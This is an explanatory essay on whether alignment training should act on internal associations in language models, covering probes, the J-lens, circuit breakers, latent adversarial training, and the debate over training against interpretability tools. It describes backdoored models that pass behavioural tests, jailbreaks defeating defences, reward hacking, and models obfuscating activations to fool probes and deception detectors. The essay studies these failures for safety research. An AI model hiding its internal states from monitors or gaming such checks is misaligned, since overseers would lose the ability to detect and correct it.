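# Should alignment training target internal associations that never surface in outputs?

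## Internal associations and the ways training can reach them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every word that might come next. Developers first train it to predict a vast body of human writing, from which it learns grammar, facts and many of the writers' prejudices. Alignment training then adjusts the model until its answers meet an intended standard of honesty, fairness or harmlessness. This training works mostly on what the model writes. People or other models grade its answers, and the training makes highly graded answers more likely.

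Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a language model between its input and its output. Its tools sometimes find stereotyped, hostile or deceptive content in a model's internal numbers that doesn't appear in its answers. A developer who finds such content can penalise it, remove it, leave it alone or try to change it indirectly. Researchers disagree about which of these is wise, partly because they disagree about how models work and partly because they disagree about what "aligned" should cover.

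An internal association is a link between two concepts that can be read in a model's internals, whether or not it affects the model's answers. It surfaces when it changes what the model writes. Suppose a company uses a language model to read résumés and recommend whom to interview. Its engineers submit the same résumé under different names and find that candidates from every ethnic group get equal recommendations. They then look inside the model and find that one group's names raise its internal signal for low competence. Saying that this association "never surfaces" can only mean that it did not surface in the tests the engineers ran.

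The assistant is invented, but real models have shown related biases. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave several commercial and open models résumés that differed only in their signals of race and gender. With short prompts and an instruction not to discriminate, the models treated the groups almost equally. When the prompts also included realistic detail, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12%. The models favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, the opposite of the invented assistant's prejudice.

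### Activations, directions and probes

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) examined four open models in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*. One of them, GPT-OSS 20B, has 24 layers and keeps 2,880 numbers per token. Each layer has two parts: attention, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron, which works on each token separately. Both parts add an update to each token's list, so the list at any layer is the starting list plus all the updates so far. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, a final step converts the total into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model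 turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one token position. A list of 2,880 numbers is a point in a space of 2,880 dimensions, and concepts often correspond to directions in that space. How far the point lies along a direction indicates how strongly the concept is present, and moving it further tends to shift the model's output toward that concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this picture as a useful approximation. Some concepts do not fit on a straight line. Models also seem to hold more concepts than they have dimensions. If so, the directions must overlap a little, and a change along one disturbs others.

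A probe is a small classifier that reads activations and scores how strongly a concept is present. The usual kind is linear. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the activation, w is the list of weights (which is also a direction) and b is the constant. Researchers get w from labelled examples, either by fitting it so that the scores separate two classes or by subtracting one class's average activation from the other's.

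Suppose that activations had only two numbers, and that the engineers had fitted a probe for low competence with w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −3. They submit one résumé twice. Under a name from group A the activation is (4, 2), and under a name from group B it is (2, 1). The scores are:

- group A: 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 − 3 = 1
- group B: 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 − 3 = −1

A score above zero counts as low competence, so the probe rates the same résumé as weak under one name and sound under the other. To remove what the probe reads, the engineers subtract from each activation its component along w. Since w has length 1, that component is simply w · h times w:

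- group A: (4, 2) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, −1.2)
- group B: (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

Both activations now score −3, so this probe can no longer distinguish the names. But the activations still differ. A new probe with weights (0.8, −0.6) would give 2 for group A and 1 for group B, separating the names as reliably as the old one did.

Real probes read demographic information very well. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti wrote 2,500 short prompts in which a user stated their gender, race and social class. Each prompt also mentioned someone with different attributes, such as a poor user's rich neighbour, so that the probes would learn to track the user. They fitted one probe per attribute at each layer, using the activation at the last token, and then tested the probes on users who had given only a name. In Magistral 24B, the gender probe reached an AUC of 0.989 on first names and the race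 probe reached 0.984 on surnames. AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random member of one class above a random member of the other, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

Those probes detect group membership. To show an association, a mention of one concept must also raise the score for another. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti measured this with occupations. When a user mentioned only a job, the gender scores in Qwen3 14B, a Chinese model, closely followed the actual share of women in that job, with a rank correlation of 0.866. Applying a competence probe to candidates' names would test the hiring assistant in the same way.

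Probe results need care even as evidence that information is present. A linear probe may score low only because the concept has a form too complicated for it. A more flexible probe may work out features from the activations that the network itself never uses, a problem discussed in Yonatan Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021). As one check, Barez and colleagues recommend fitting the same probe to random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its success on the real labels is weak evidence.

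### The J-lens

A probe tests only for concepts that a researcher has chosen in advance. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, produces a list of words without needing a chosen concept. Anthropic's researchers introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

Take the residual stream at some layer and token, and nudge it slightly. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final layer's numbers, at that token and at every later one. For small nudges the shift is proportional to the nudge, and a table of numbers called the Jacobian matrix records the proportions. The researchers computed this matrix over many token positions in a thousand prompts and took the average, J, for each layer. To read an activation h, they multiply it by J and send the result through the model's own final step, the one that scores every token in the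 vocabulary:

readout = softmax(W · norm(J h))

W is the matrix that turns the last layer's numbers into word scores, norm is a rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the activation disposes the model to say, now or later, on average across contexts. The Jacobian is averaged because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes the general disposition to mention a concept with the way that particular prompt uses it.

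*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, tests the method on a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, with a prompt that began a fact about "the animal that spins webs" without using the word "spider". "Spiders" topped the list in layers 22 to 24 of 34, and at layer 25 the list shifted to words such as "legs" and "claws".

In the models Anthropic studied, only about 25 of these word directions are strongly active at a time. The J-space is the set of activations that such small combinations of these directions can produce. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in activations, so most of what a model represents lies outside it. Even so, Anthropic has used the J-lens to find signs of misbehaviour that did not appear in a model's answers.

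The J-lens can identify only concepts with single-token names, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate entries. It also doesn't show how the words it lists are related. If "weak" and "unqualified" appeared over a candidate's name in the hiring assistant, the list would not show whether the model was applying those words to the candidate or representing a prejudice that it attributed to other people. Some lists make no sense to a human reader, and most are noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Failing to find an association with the J-lens is therefore poor evidence that it is absent, particularly if the association works as automatically as grammar does.

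### What a silent association might be

The engineers know that their probe fires on group A's names and that the recommendations are equal. Several quite different situations would produce both findings.

The information may be encoded but unused. Networks encode a good deal of information that no later step uses. Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) with models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some models on a control dataset where a linguistic property, such as the tense of the main verb, could not help with the task. Probes recovered the property from these models about as well as from models trained on the ordinary data. *What do your logits know?* (2026) collects more cases where activations contain information missing from the output, including some where probes recovered the correct answer when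 the model had written a false one. If the assistant's association is of this kind, the competence signal is in the residual stream, but no later layer uses it to form a recommendation.

Or the model may use the information and then correct for it. For example, the association might lower group A's internal rating by one point in the middle layers, and a later layer, shaped by earlier fairness training, might add the point back. The recommendations are then equal because the two errors cancel, but only as long as the errors remain equal in size.

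The association may instead be a tendency that appears under untested conditions. An engineer who tested only Karvonen and Marks's short prompts would have found almost no bias in models that showed plenty of it when the prompts included a company description.

These situations can overlap. A model that ignores a signal on every résumé in the test set may use it on a longer prompt, and a correction that works on plain applications may fail on unusual ones. Developers need to distinguish the situations because each calls for a different response. Penalising an unused signal does nothing for applicants. A correction that works only by luck needs to be strengthened, or made unnecessary by removing what it corrects. A tendency that the tests missed may already be harming people.

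A probe alone cannot tell these situations apart, because it reads one activation at one place, and they differ in what later layers do with that activation or in what would happen on other prompts. In the worked example, group A scores 1 in every case.

Causal interventions reveal more, because engineers change the activation while the model is running and observe the effect on the output. One such intervention is ablation, the subtraction described above. If the association is unused, ablating it should leave the recommendations unchanged. If a later layer corrects for it, ablation removes the error but leaves the correction, so the recommendations should shift in favor of group A's candidates. But if the correcting layer depends on the signal that the engineers removed, the correction disappears along with the error and the output stays the same.

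Another kind is a swap. The engineers could give group A's activation the value that group B has along w and leave everything else unchanged, which turns (4, 2) into (2.8, 0.4) and its score from 1 into −1. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the J-lens research, explains that such a test checks whether a pattern affects the model's answer or only records it, as a scoreboard records a game. Researchers asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to think of a sport and then name it. The J-lens showed "Soccer" just before Claude answered "soccer". When they replaced the "Soccer" pattern with an equally strong "Rugby" pattern, Claude answered "rugby", so the pattern did affect the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" likewise changed Claude's answer about the number of legs from 8 to 6. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti ran a comparable test on their demographic directions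 by steering, or adding or subtracting a direction in the activations. As they steered along the race direction, the models' guesses about where a user's parents came from moved from Nigeria towards France.

A change in the output is good evidence that the model uses the representation researchers altered, but an unchanged output is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. An engineer who had tried only the continuation would have wrongly concluded that the swapped representation did nothing. Swaps can also fail for simpler reasons, such as being too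 weak. When the researchers swapped one country for another, the answer changed as intended in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap.

An intervention only partly substitutes for testing the model under conditions nobody has tried. The engineers could amplify the competence signal and see whether group A's recommendations fall. If the recommendations fall, the association can affect the output. Only testing a wider range of prompts can show whether any real application would raise the signal that much.

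### How training can act on an association

The simplest method is to train on outputs only. Graders score the assistant's recommendations, and the activations change as a by-product. This does little to change an association that never surfaces in outputs. If the recommendations are already equal and the grades depend only on them, the grades provide no signal of an internal problem.

A developer can supply that signal by using the probe in training. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, distinguishes two ways to do this. Both use a probe penalty, which counts against the model in training whenever the probe detects the unwanted concept.

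One method puts the probe's score into the reward. In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to write answers that earn high rewards. The developer subtracts some multiple of the probe's score from that reward. Training then favours whatever happened to go with low scores, but the reward doesn't show how the probe works or which activations would have scored lower.

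The other puts the score into the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, and lets the gradient pass through the probe. The gradient gives, for each adjustable number in the network, the direction of change that reduces the loss fastest. With the loss

total loss = task loss + λ (w · h + b)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty, the penalty's gradient with respect to the activation is λw. Training therefore gets an exact recipe: move h in the direction opposite to w. In the worked example this pulls group A's activation from (4, 2) towards (2.8, 0.4), where it scores the same as group B's. Nothing in the penalty acts on the other direction, (0.8, −0.6), along which the two names also differ.

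With either kind of penalty, the developer can keep the probe fixed or refit it as the model changes. Nanda worries more about refitting, because it keeps penalizing the concept as its representation changes and may produce a model that no probe can read. He also considers it an open question how much harder a probe is to defeat when no gradient passes through it during training.

Editing needs no penalty. The developer directly changes the activations while the model runs, or permanently changes the weights, the network's adjustable numbers. Karvonen and Marks used a mild form of activation editing. Deleting the race and gender directions outright had left some models unable to give valid answers, so they moved every activation to the midpoint between the two groups along each direction. For the invented assistant, the midpoint along w is 3, and the edited activations are (3.4, 1.2) for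 group A and (2.6, 1.8) for group B, so both now score 0. Developers can also make such edits during training, so that the model learns its task with the concept suppressed.

The remaining way to reach internal associations is to train on other text. A model uses the same weights for everything it writes, so training it on one kind of passage can change its activations on another. Anthropic's version of this approach, counterfactual reflection training, trains a model on what it would say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect, but does not train its behavior in the task itself.

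All these routes can end with a probe that no longer fires, which could mean either that training removed the unwanted trait or that it only made the trait harder to detect. The second outcome is called obfuscation, and it takes two forms. With obfuscated activations, the model's internal representation changes so that the probe no longer fires. With an obfuscated policy, the model still misbehaves but writes different text that the original probe scores as harmless.

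If the hiring company's probe stops firing on group A's names, the association could be gone, or it could have moved to where the probe does not detect it. The engineers could find out with a held-out measure, a test of alignment that stays informative because they kept it out of training, but every detector they train against is one fewer to hold out. They must decide whether and how training should act on an association that no output has yet shown, when the attempt may leave them unable to tell whether it worked.

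## The view that undesirable associations should be trained out

The hiring company's engineers could decide to train out the association their probe found. Advisers who favour this worry that it could harm applicants unlike those in the tests, even if it has not yet harmed anyone. A test suite holds a limited number of prompts, while a deployed assistant will receive résumés in odd formats, long instructions from managers and messages from people trying to make it misbehave. On this view, a harmful association is a risk even while it has no effect, because some input could connect it to the recommendation and nobody knows in advance which one will.

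Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) give the general form of the argument in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. A model has too many possible inputs for developers to search, so some failures escape every test, including rare accidents and backdoors (hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger). Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, may not reach these failures because it supervises only what the model writes. Casper and colleagues cite earlier researchers who likened fine-tuning to changing a wrapper around a stable set of abilities. Others have revived supposedly suppressed abilities by deleting some of a model's weights or training it on a few examples.

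Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, showed that a model can pass its safety tests and still carry a hazard in its internal activations. They fine-tuned three small open models to keep refusing harmful requests in ordinary use, but to comply when the researchers added a small fixed vector to the activations at one middle layer. The training also pushed each model's internal state towards that of an openly harmful model. The altered models refused direct harmful requests at least as reliably as the originals, and a probe that separated refusals from compliant answers almost perfectly classified both the same way. The researchers then searched for small changes to the activations that would produce compliance. The search succeeded on 54 to 86% of prompts for the altered models and 3 to 48% for the originals. Random changes of the same size succeeded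 on at most 12%.

The altered models resemble the hiring assistant in that they contain something harmful but give acceptable answers. But Jiang and colleagues built them on purpose and do not claim that ordinary training produces such models, so the experiment shows that the combination is possible but not how common it is. Because the probe failed, a training penalty based on it would have corrected nothing.

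### Internal targets and the easiest path

Some aims are hard to express as a grade on an answer. In the February 2026 essay that distinguishes the kinds of probe penalty, Nanda gives the examples of whether a model did something for the right reasons and whether it behaved well only because it detected that it was being trained or watched. Grades on recommendations cannot distinguish an assistant that ignores names from one that marks group A down and then compensates, but a training signal taken from the activations could favour the first.

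A probe's score is only a proxy for what engineers care about, but Nanda replies that all training puts pressure on some proxy for the behaviour developers want. By current convention, developers train freely on a model's behaviour, avoid training on its chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before its answer) and mostly leave its internals alone. He sees no fundamental reason to draw the line there. Whether internal proxies are worse than others depends on open questions, such as whether researchers can still fit a working probe after training against an old one. He thinks the strongest reason to treat internals differently is that developers may need them untouched for auditing, though he doubts that auditing tools are reliable enough yet to settle the matter.

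Nanda also has a view about when an internal intervention will work. Gradient descent, the standard way of reducing the loss, tends to take the easiest path. Suppose that a model can do well on its training task in a bad way or a good way, and that the bad way is easier to learn by some amount d. The developers add an intervention that blocks the bad way, and training could defeat the intervention at some difficulty r. The good way wins if

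r > d

So the intervention only needs to be harder to defeat than the good solution is to learn. If there is no good solution, almost any intervention will eventually break. As evidence that an intervention can meet this standard, Nanda cites a method that suppresses an unwanted concept during fine-tuning, which he says seems to work to some extent.

Suppose the hiring company trains its assistant to predict recruiters' past decisions. If those recruiters marked down candidates from group A, the assistant can reproduce their decisions only by using the candidates' names, and training will tend to make it do so in a way the probe doesn't detect. If the recruiters were fair, the assistant loses little accuracy by ignoring names, because skills and experience predict the decisions just as well.

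A silent association looks like a favourable case, because equal recommendations suggest that the task does not depend on it. But r may also be small. As in the worked example, a small shift can meet a fixed probe's criterion while the names still differ along another direction. Engineers would have to test whether removing the association is easier than hiding it.

Nanda wants researchers to study such training, but he does not know whether developers should use it on the most advanced models, and he says his own intuitions about which versions are dangerous need checking. He also expects the purpose of the training to matter. He worries less about teaching a model to adapt to a user's culture than about training against reward hacking (earning high rewards by exploiting flaws in a task), because the latter training might also damage developers' ability to detect deception.

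### Intentional design

Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes a more ambitious programme in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. Developers now train a model, evaluate it, change the data and try again, which Goodfire compares to a control system without feedback. It proposes to observe what each example would teach the model and choose which of those lessons the model keeps.

The company illustrates the idea with a passage in which a model does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such passages would teach both arithmetic and pirate speech. To separate the two, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations down into many directions, called features, of which only a few are active at once. Researchers give each feature a label in ordinary language. The effect of the passage on feature i is roughly

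effect = average over tokens of a × (f · g)

where f is the feature's direction, a is how strongly the feature is active at a token, and g is the gradient of the loss at that point in the residual stream. The result is a labelled list of what the passage would change. A developer, or another language model working from written principles, could then accept the arithmetic and reject the pirate speech. It might even be possible to reverse a lesson, so that examples of pirate speech teach the model not to use it.

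Deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails because training on the data still reinforces pirate speech, so the model learns another way to produce it. Goodfire says that other algorithms avoid this, and calls their principle "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation, the computation that produces gradients). Its early evidence comes from experiments on false statements, in which a probe on a frozen copy of the model supplied the reward and kept working through long training. Goodfire also suggests training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another, so that the result can still be checked, but concedes that this is still hypothetical.

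The method could appeal to the hiring company because its record of past decisions contains useful lessons about experience alongside harmful ones about names, and the engineers could keep only the useful ones. But Goodfire's example concerns a habit that appears in the model's writing, where anyone can check whether the method worked. Goodfire also expects most of the early benefits in post-training, after the model has formed most of its representations. A link between names and competence could easily have formed before then, during the initial training on human text, and the engineers would have to remove it, which is harder than preventing it. Goodfire also says that its current techniques shape only fairly simple behaviours, and that the meaning of a model's components may drift during training.

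### Byrnes's condition

Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) makes a much narrower case. Byrnes agrees with critics that the straightforward method, feeding an interpretability tool's output into a language model's reward or loss, is "almost definitely a very bad idea". He makes an exception for a tool thorough enough to detect every problematic thought, but considers such a tool a long shot.

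He thinks the human brain nevertheless does something similar without the same problem. A person can be distressed merely by believing that a distant friend is suffering. Byrnes infers that the brain's reward system responds to particular activity inside the person's learned model of the world, much as a probe responds to activations. This does not ruin the signal, he argues, because the brain stores beliefs and desires in different places and updates them in different ways. In his simplified picture, a thought or plan is a list of numbers, b, and the person's desires are a list of weights, v:

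appeal of the plan = v · b

The reward depends on what the brain reads in the beliefs b, but it directly updates only v. Learning to predict the world updates b, so a person who would rather not know that a friend is ill still learns it from the evidence. The reward therefore does not directly push the beliefs into a form that the reward system would misread.

The hiring assistant fails this condition because a gradient from the competence probe changes the layers that produce the activations the probe reads. One reader of the essay suggested updating only the parameters responsible for a model's desires, but acknowledged that a language model may not have separate parameters for them.

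Meeting the condition would not make a system safe either. In a note added on 13 February 2026, Byrnes imagines a deception detector connected to the reward. If the system happens to deceive in a way the detector misses, the reward could make that form of deception more frequent, even though it did not directly create it. Byrnes also notes that human compassion is less reliable than this account of the brain might suggest. He calls the approach worth studying but leaves open whether it is workable.

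### Circuit breakers

Most of the experimental support for changing a model's internals comes from robustness research, which tries to stop models from producing harmful text even when prompts are designed to defeat their safety training. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argued in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that ordinary training teaches a model to refuse but leaves intact the processes that produce harmful answers, so an attacker who gets past the refusal can still use them. Circuit breakers disrupt those processes regardless of which prompt triggers them.

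The method needs a set of harmful texts and a set of texts to preserve, such as ordinary conversations and proper refusals. A frozen copy of the original model supplies a reference activation for each text. On harmful text, training reduces the rerouting loss:

rerouting loss = max(0, cos(h_old, h_new))

Here h_old is the original model's activation, h_new is the activation of the model in training, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training turns the new activation until it no longer points at all in the old direction. If h_old were (4, 2), an h_new of (−1, 2) would bring the loss to zero, since 4 × (−1) + 2 × 2 = 0. On the other texts, training reduces the distance between the two activations:

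retain loss = ‖h_old − h_new‖

The total loss is a weighted sum of the rerouting and retention losses. During training, the rerouting weight falls to half its initial value, and the retention weight rises from zero to that same level.

Zou and colleagues tested the resulting models with plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack. Mistral 7B's average compliance rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8%, and Llama 3 8B's from 38.1% to 3.8%. General ability scores dropped by less than 1%. Protection depended on how closely the tested harm resembled the harms in the training data, so the method did not find and remove a general core of harmfulness.

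The researchers also tried using a probe to stop the unmodified model in the middle of an answer. Across five of the test conditions, their better probe cut Llama's average compliance from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers, while the model refused harmless requests equally often. Monitoring therefore gave most of the benefit of circuit breakers, although the attackers in this comparison did not know about the probe.

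### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's activations and trains it to behave well anyway. An optimisation procedure acts as the adversary and searches for the most damaging disturbance of a limited size. Casper and colleagues treat the model as two parts. The earlier layers, f, turn an input x into activations, and the later layers, g, turn the activations into an output. The training problem is

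min over θ, max over δ: L(g(f(x) + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where y is the desired output, L is the loss, θ stands for the model's weights, δ is the disturbance and ε is its maximum size. The adversary chooses δ to make the loss as large as possible, and training adjusts θ to bring it down again. Developers don't need an input that causes the failure, because a disturbance may activate the same internal machinery directly.

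The results were mixed. In an image classifier, perturbing activations improved the balance between ordinary accuracy and robustness to new attacks much more than perturbing inputs did. In a text classifier, the advantage was about 1%. With Llama 2 7B, the better method for removing backdoors depended on the dataset, and some settings left a backdoor more firmly embedded than before.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the adversary a specific target. Each of their prompts came with a harmless completion, y, and a harmful one, z:

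- adversary: min over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), z)
- model: min over θ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

The adversary looks for the disturbance that makes the harmful completion most likely, and the model learns to give the harmless one despite it.

One of their experiments resembles the problem of silent associations. They took five models that other researchers had trained to answer harmfully whenever a prompt contained a secret trigger. Without using the trigger, they trained the models to prefer harmless answers to harmful ones. In one model, this raised a safety score measured with the trigger present only from −12.9 to −8.7, while adding latent adversarial training raised it to 2.7. The method largely suppressed a behaviour that ordinary prompts would not reveal, though the researchers knew roughly what kind of harm to train against.

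Latent adversarial training was less thorough at removing knowledge. After training models to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity material, Sheshadri and colleagues retrained them repeatedly on two examples of that material. This recovered an average of 74.7% of the lost performance in models trained with existing methods alone, and 59.9% in those that also had latent adversarial training. They say their results support, but do not confirm, the hypothesis that the method removes the circuitry responsible for unwanted behaviour. All their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

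In the hiring assistant, the adversary would look for a disturbance that makes the assistant reject a qualified candidate from group A. It might move the activation one unit along the probe's direction, from (4, 2) to (4.6, 2.8), which raises the low-competence score from 1 to 2. Training would then teach the assistant to recommend the candidate anyway. This could make the association harmless without removing it, so the probe might still fire. That result would satisfy engineers worried only about future harm, but not those who wanted the association gone.

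### How the methods held up

Both methods did worse in later tests. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, strengthened one of the original attacks and defeated the defence every time, although the attack required access that ordinary users lack. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) found that protection learned from single exchanges did not carry over to some longer conversations.

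Other researchers still thought the approach was worth building on. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of safeguards for models that anyone can download and modify, cited earlier benchmarking in which circuit breakers resisted tampering better than competing methods. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) extended the circuit-breaker loss to separate harmful from harmless representations more clearly, and cut the success rate of one class of attack on Llama 3 8B from 29% to 5%.

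In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (February 2026), Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues compared defences by trying several kinds of attack on versions of Llama 3 8B, using 100 harmful behaviours. Latent adversarial training blocked most of the attacks most of the time, but at least one attack succeeded for 94 of the 100 behaviours. The figure was the same for circuit breakers, and 100 for the undefended model. Latent adversarial training also made the model less helpful, lowering its score from 0.66 to 0.44 on a test of whether it answers harmless questions that sound dangerous.

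Hu and colleagues blame training data that covers too little of the language people use. When they trained on far more varied prompts and also disturbed the model's numerical representations of the input, the number of behaviours that at least one attack could elicit fell to 36. With varied prompts alone, the number was 88. This weakens the standing-hazard argument without refuting it. The argument starts from the fact that output tests cover too few situations, but the activations that developers train on also come from a limited set of prompts. Disturbing them covers only some of the untested situations.

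### From harmful outputs to silent associations

Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training target representations that cause harmful outputs. They therefore offer only indirect support for training on associations that never surface in outputs, and one method extends to such associations better than the other.

Circuit breakers are poorly suited to the hiring assistant. They can make a model incoherent when the unwanted representation appears, which is acceptable for text the model should never write. But the competence signal appears when the assistant reads résumés from group A, which it has to assess. Rerouting its activations on those résumés could damage its judgement of the candidates the engineers wanted to protect.

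Latent adversarial training fits better, since it trains the model to give the right answer even when its internal states are disturbed. It is most useful if the association is a tendency that would surface under untested conditions, as the backdoors did. But Casper and colleagues point out that some internal states cannot arise from any real input, so the training may make the model somewhat less helpful in order to protect against situations that never occur.

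Two newer works suggest that training can prevent harms that the training data never mentions. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) applied latent adversarial training to abstract personality traits and reports robustness comparable to the usual version with about a thousandth of the examples. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) explains that the adversary pushes the model towards agreeing with an undesirable statement about itself, and the model learns to give the desirable response anyway. If training on a trait can prevent unmentioned harms, training against a prejudice might prevent forms of discrimination that nobody has thought to test for. However, robustness against attacks is measured from outputs, so it does not show what happened to associations that had no effect on them.

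For a direct comparison between training activations and training outputs, the best evidence is an experiment by Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They wanted models to ignore irrelevant cues, such as a user's mistaken opinion or misleading text around a harmful request. They paired each prompt containing a cue with a clean version. One method trained the model to write the answer it had given to the clean prompt. The other trained its activations to match:

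loss = average of ‖h_new(prompt with cue) − h_old(clean prompt)‖²

The average covers every layer and the tokens that the two prompts share at the end. An initial test showed that matching activations could work. When the researchers copied clean activations into Gemma 2 2B while it read prompts with cues, the model resisted the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. In training, matching activations and training on outputs reduced deference to users' mistakes equally well, but training on outputs was better at preventing harmful answers.

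A candidate's name is also an irrelevant cue, so the hiring company could try either method, using résumés with and without names. As long as the recommendations do not differ by name, only activation training would have much to correct. If the engineers found a prompt that made the bias appear in the recommendations, Irpan and colleagues' results suggest that training on outputs would work at least as well. Activation training has an advantage only when they cannot find such a prompt, and then they cannot use changes in the recommendations to judge whether it worked.

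## The view that internals should be kept out of training so that they can be inspected

When no prompt makes the bias appear, the probe is the engineers' only evidence about the association. Many AI safety researchers think developers should not train against evidence like this, because a low score is weak evidence that the association is gone once the model has been trained to lower that score. They think the engineers should change the assistant by other means, such as fairer training data, and use the probe only to check the result.

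### From a warning to a rule

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that advanced AI could be catastrophic, stated the worry in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). If developers penalise a model whenever a detector finds an unaligned thought, the penalty favours models with fewer such thoughts, but also models whose unaligned thoughts are harder to detect. As he put it, "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". He expected both effects and did not say which would be larger.

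Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) turned this warning into a prohibition. A model produces an output X by some method M, and developers study M with a technique T. Mowshowitz would let them train on X but never on M or T, because they rely on T to detect misbehavior. In the hiring company's case, X is the recommendation, M is the processing that leads to it, and T is the competence probe. The engineers could reward equal recommendations but would have to keep the probe's score out of the reward and the loss.

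The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects even to training on outputs, according to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), an essay on the dispute. He argues that rewarding answers that look good also rewards bad behaviour that looks good, and that the problems that remain are harder to notice. He would prefer to write the intended goal directly into the network, which would require understanding its internals far better than anyone does now.

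Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed a narrower rule in a comment on that essay. He sees no strong principled reason to train on behaviour but not on the chain of thought, since good behaviour in training is itself only a proxy for good behaviour when the stakes are high. He considers it essential that developers keep some test, and anything remotely similar to it, out of training, so that they can argue that the model has not learned to fool that test. He thinks the chain of thought is the best candidate and would like to have several such tests. Under this rule, the hiring company could train against its probe if it had a quite different way to find out how the assistant treats names. A second linear probe fitted to the same résumés would probably be too similar.

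In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda saw no fundamental reason to treat internals differently from behaviour. Bronson Schoen, another safety researcher, answered with the idea of a held-out test, which he based on causal order. Activations give rise to the chain of thought, which leads to the answer, so developers who train on answers can still check the reasoning and the activations behind it. If they train on the activations and the bad signs disappear, they have nothing further back to check, and obfuscated activations are an obvious explanation.

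Schoen also complained of an "inverted burden of proof". He expects companies to adopt any useful technique unless somebody has already shown that it causes obfuscation, when they ought to show first that it does not. He fears this will happen with a method that seems to fix reward hacking by training against an internal detector, at a company that has no other detector it can be confident in. Nanda replied that obfuscation would be easy to demonstrate, and that he would probably give the project to a junior researcher. He added that interpretability includes many techniques, so a model that linear probes can no longer read might still be readable with non-linear probes, or with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. Schoen and Nanda disagree more about what companies will do before the results of such experiments are in than about whether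 to run them.

### MacDermott's calculation

In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025), Matt MacDermott argues that discarding a model because it failed a test has a different effect from penalizing failure during training, not just a weaker one. He imagines developers with a long list of training methods, 10% of which produce an aligned model. They have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The test is also easy to circumvent, because a very small change to the weights of a misaligned model that fails would make it pass while leaving it misaligned.

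Suppose developers train 1,000 models, 100 of them aligned. They can run the test after training and discard the models that fail, or they can add a term to the training loss that penalizes failing the test.

| Use of the test | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Chance that a passing model is aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard models that fail | 90 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 50% |
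| Penalise failure in training | 100 of 100 | 900 of 900 | 10% |

The 50% follows from the assumptions by Bayes' rule, but the 10% does not strictly follow, because nobody can be sure how a penalty will affect training. MacDermott thinks 10% is the likely result because the easiest way for training to satisfy the penalty is to make that small change to the weights and leave the misalignment in place.

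He gives an everyday parallel. Alice and Bob each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker, and both test people by asking them to translate "I want a million pounds". Alice stops strangers and asks them, and the first to succeed probably speaks French. Bob uses the same test but announces the prize and the phrase on a poster, so the first passer-by looks up the translation and collects the money.

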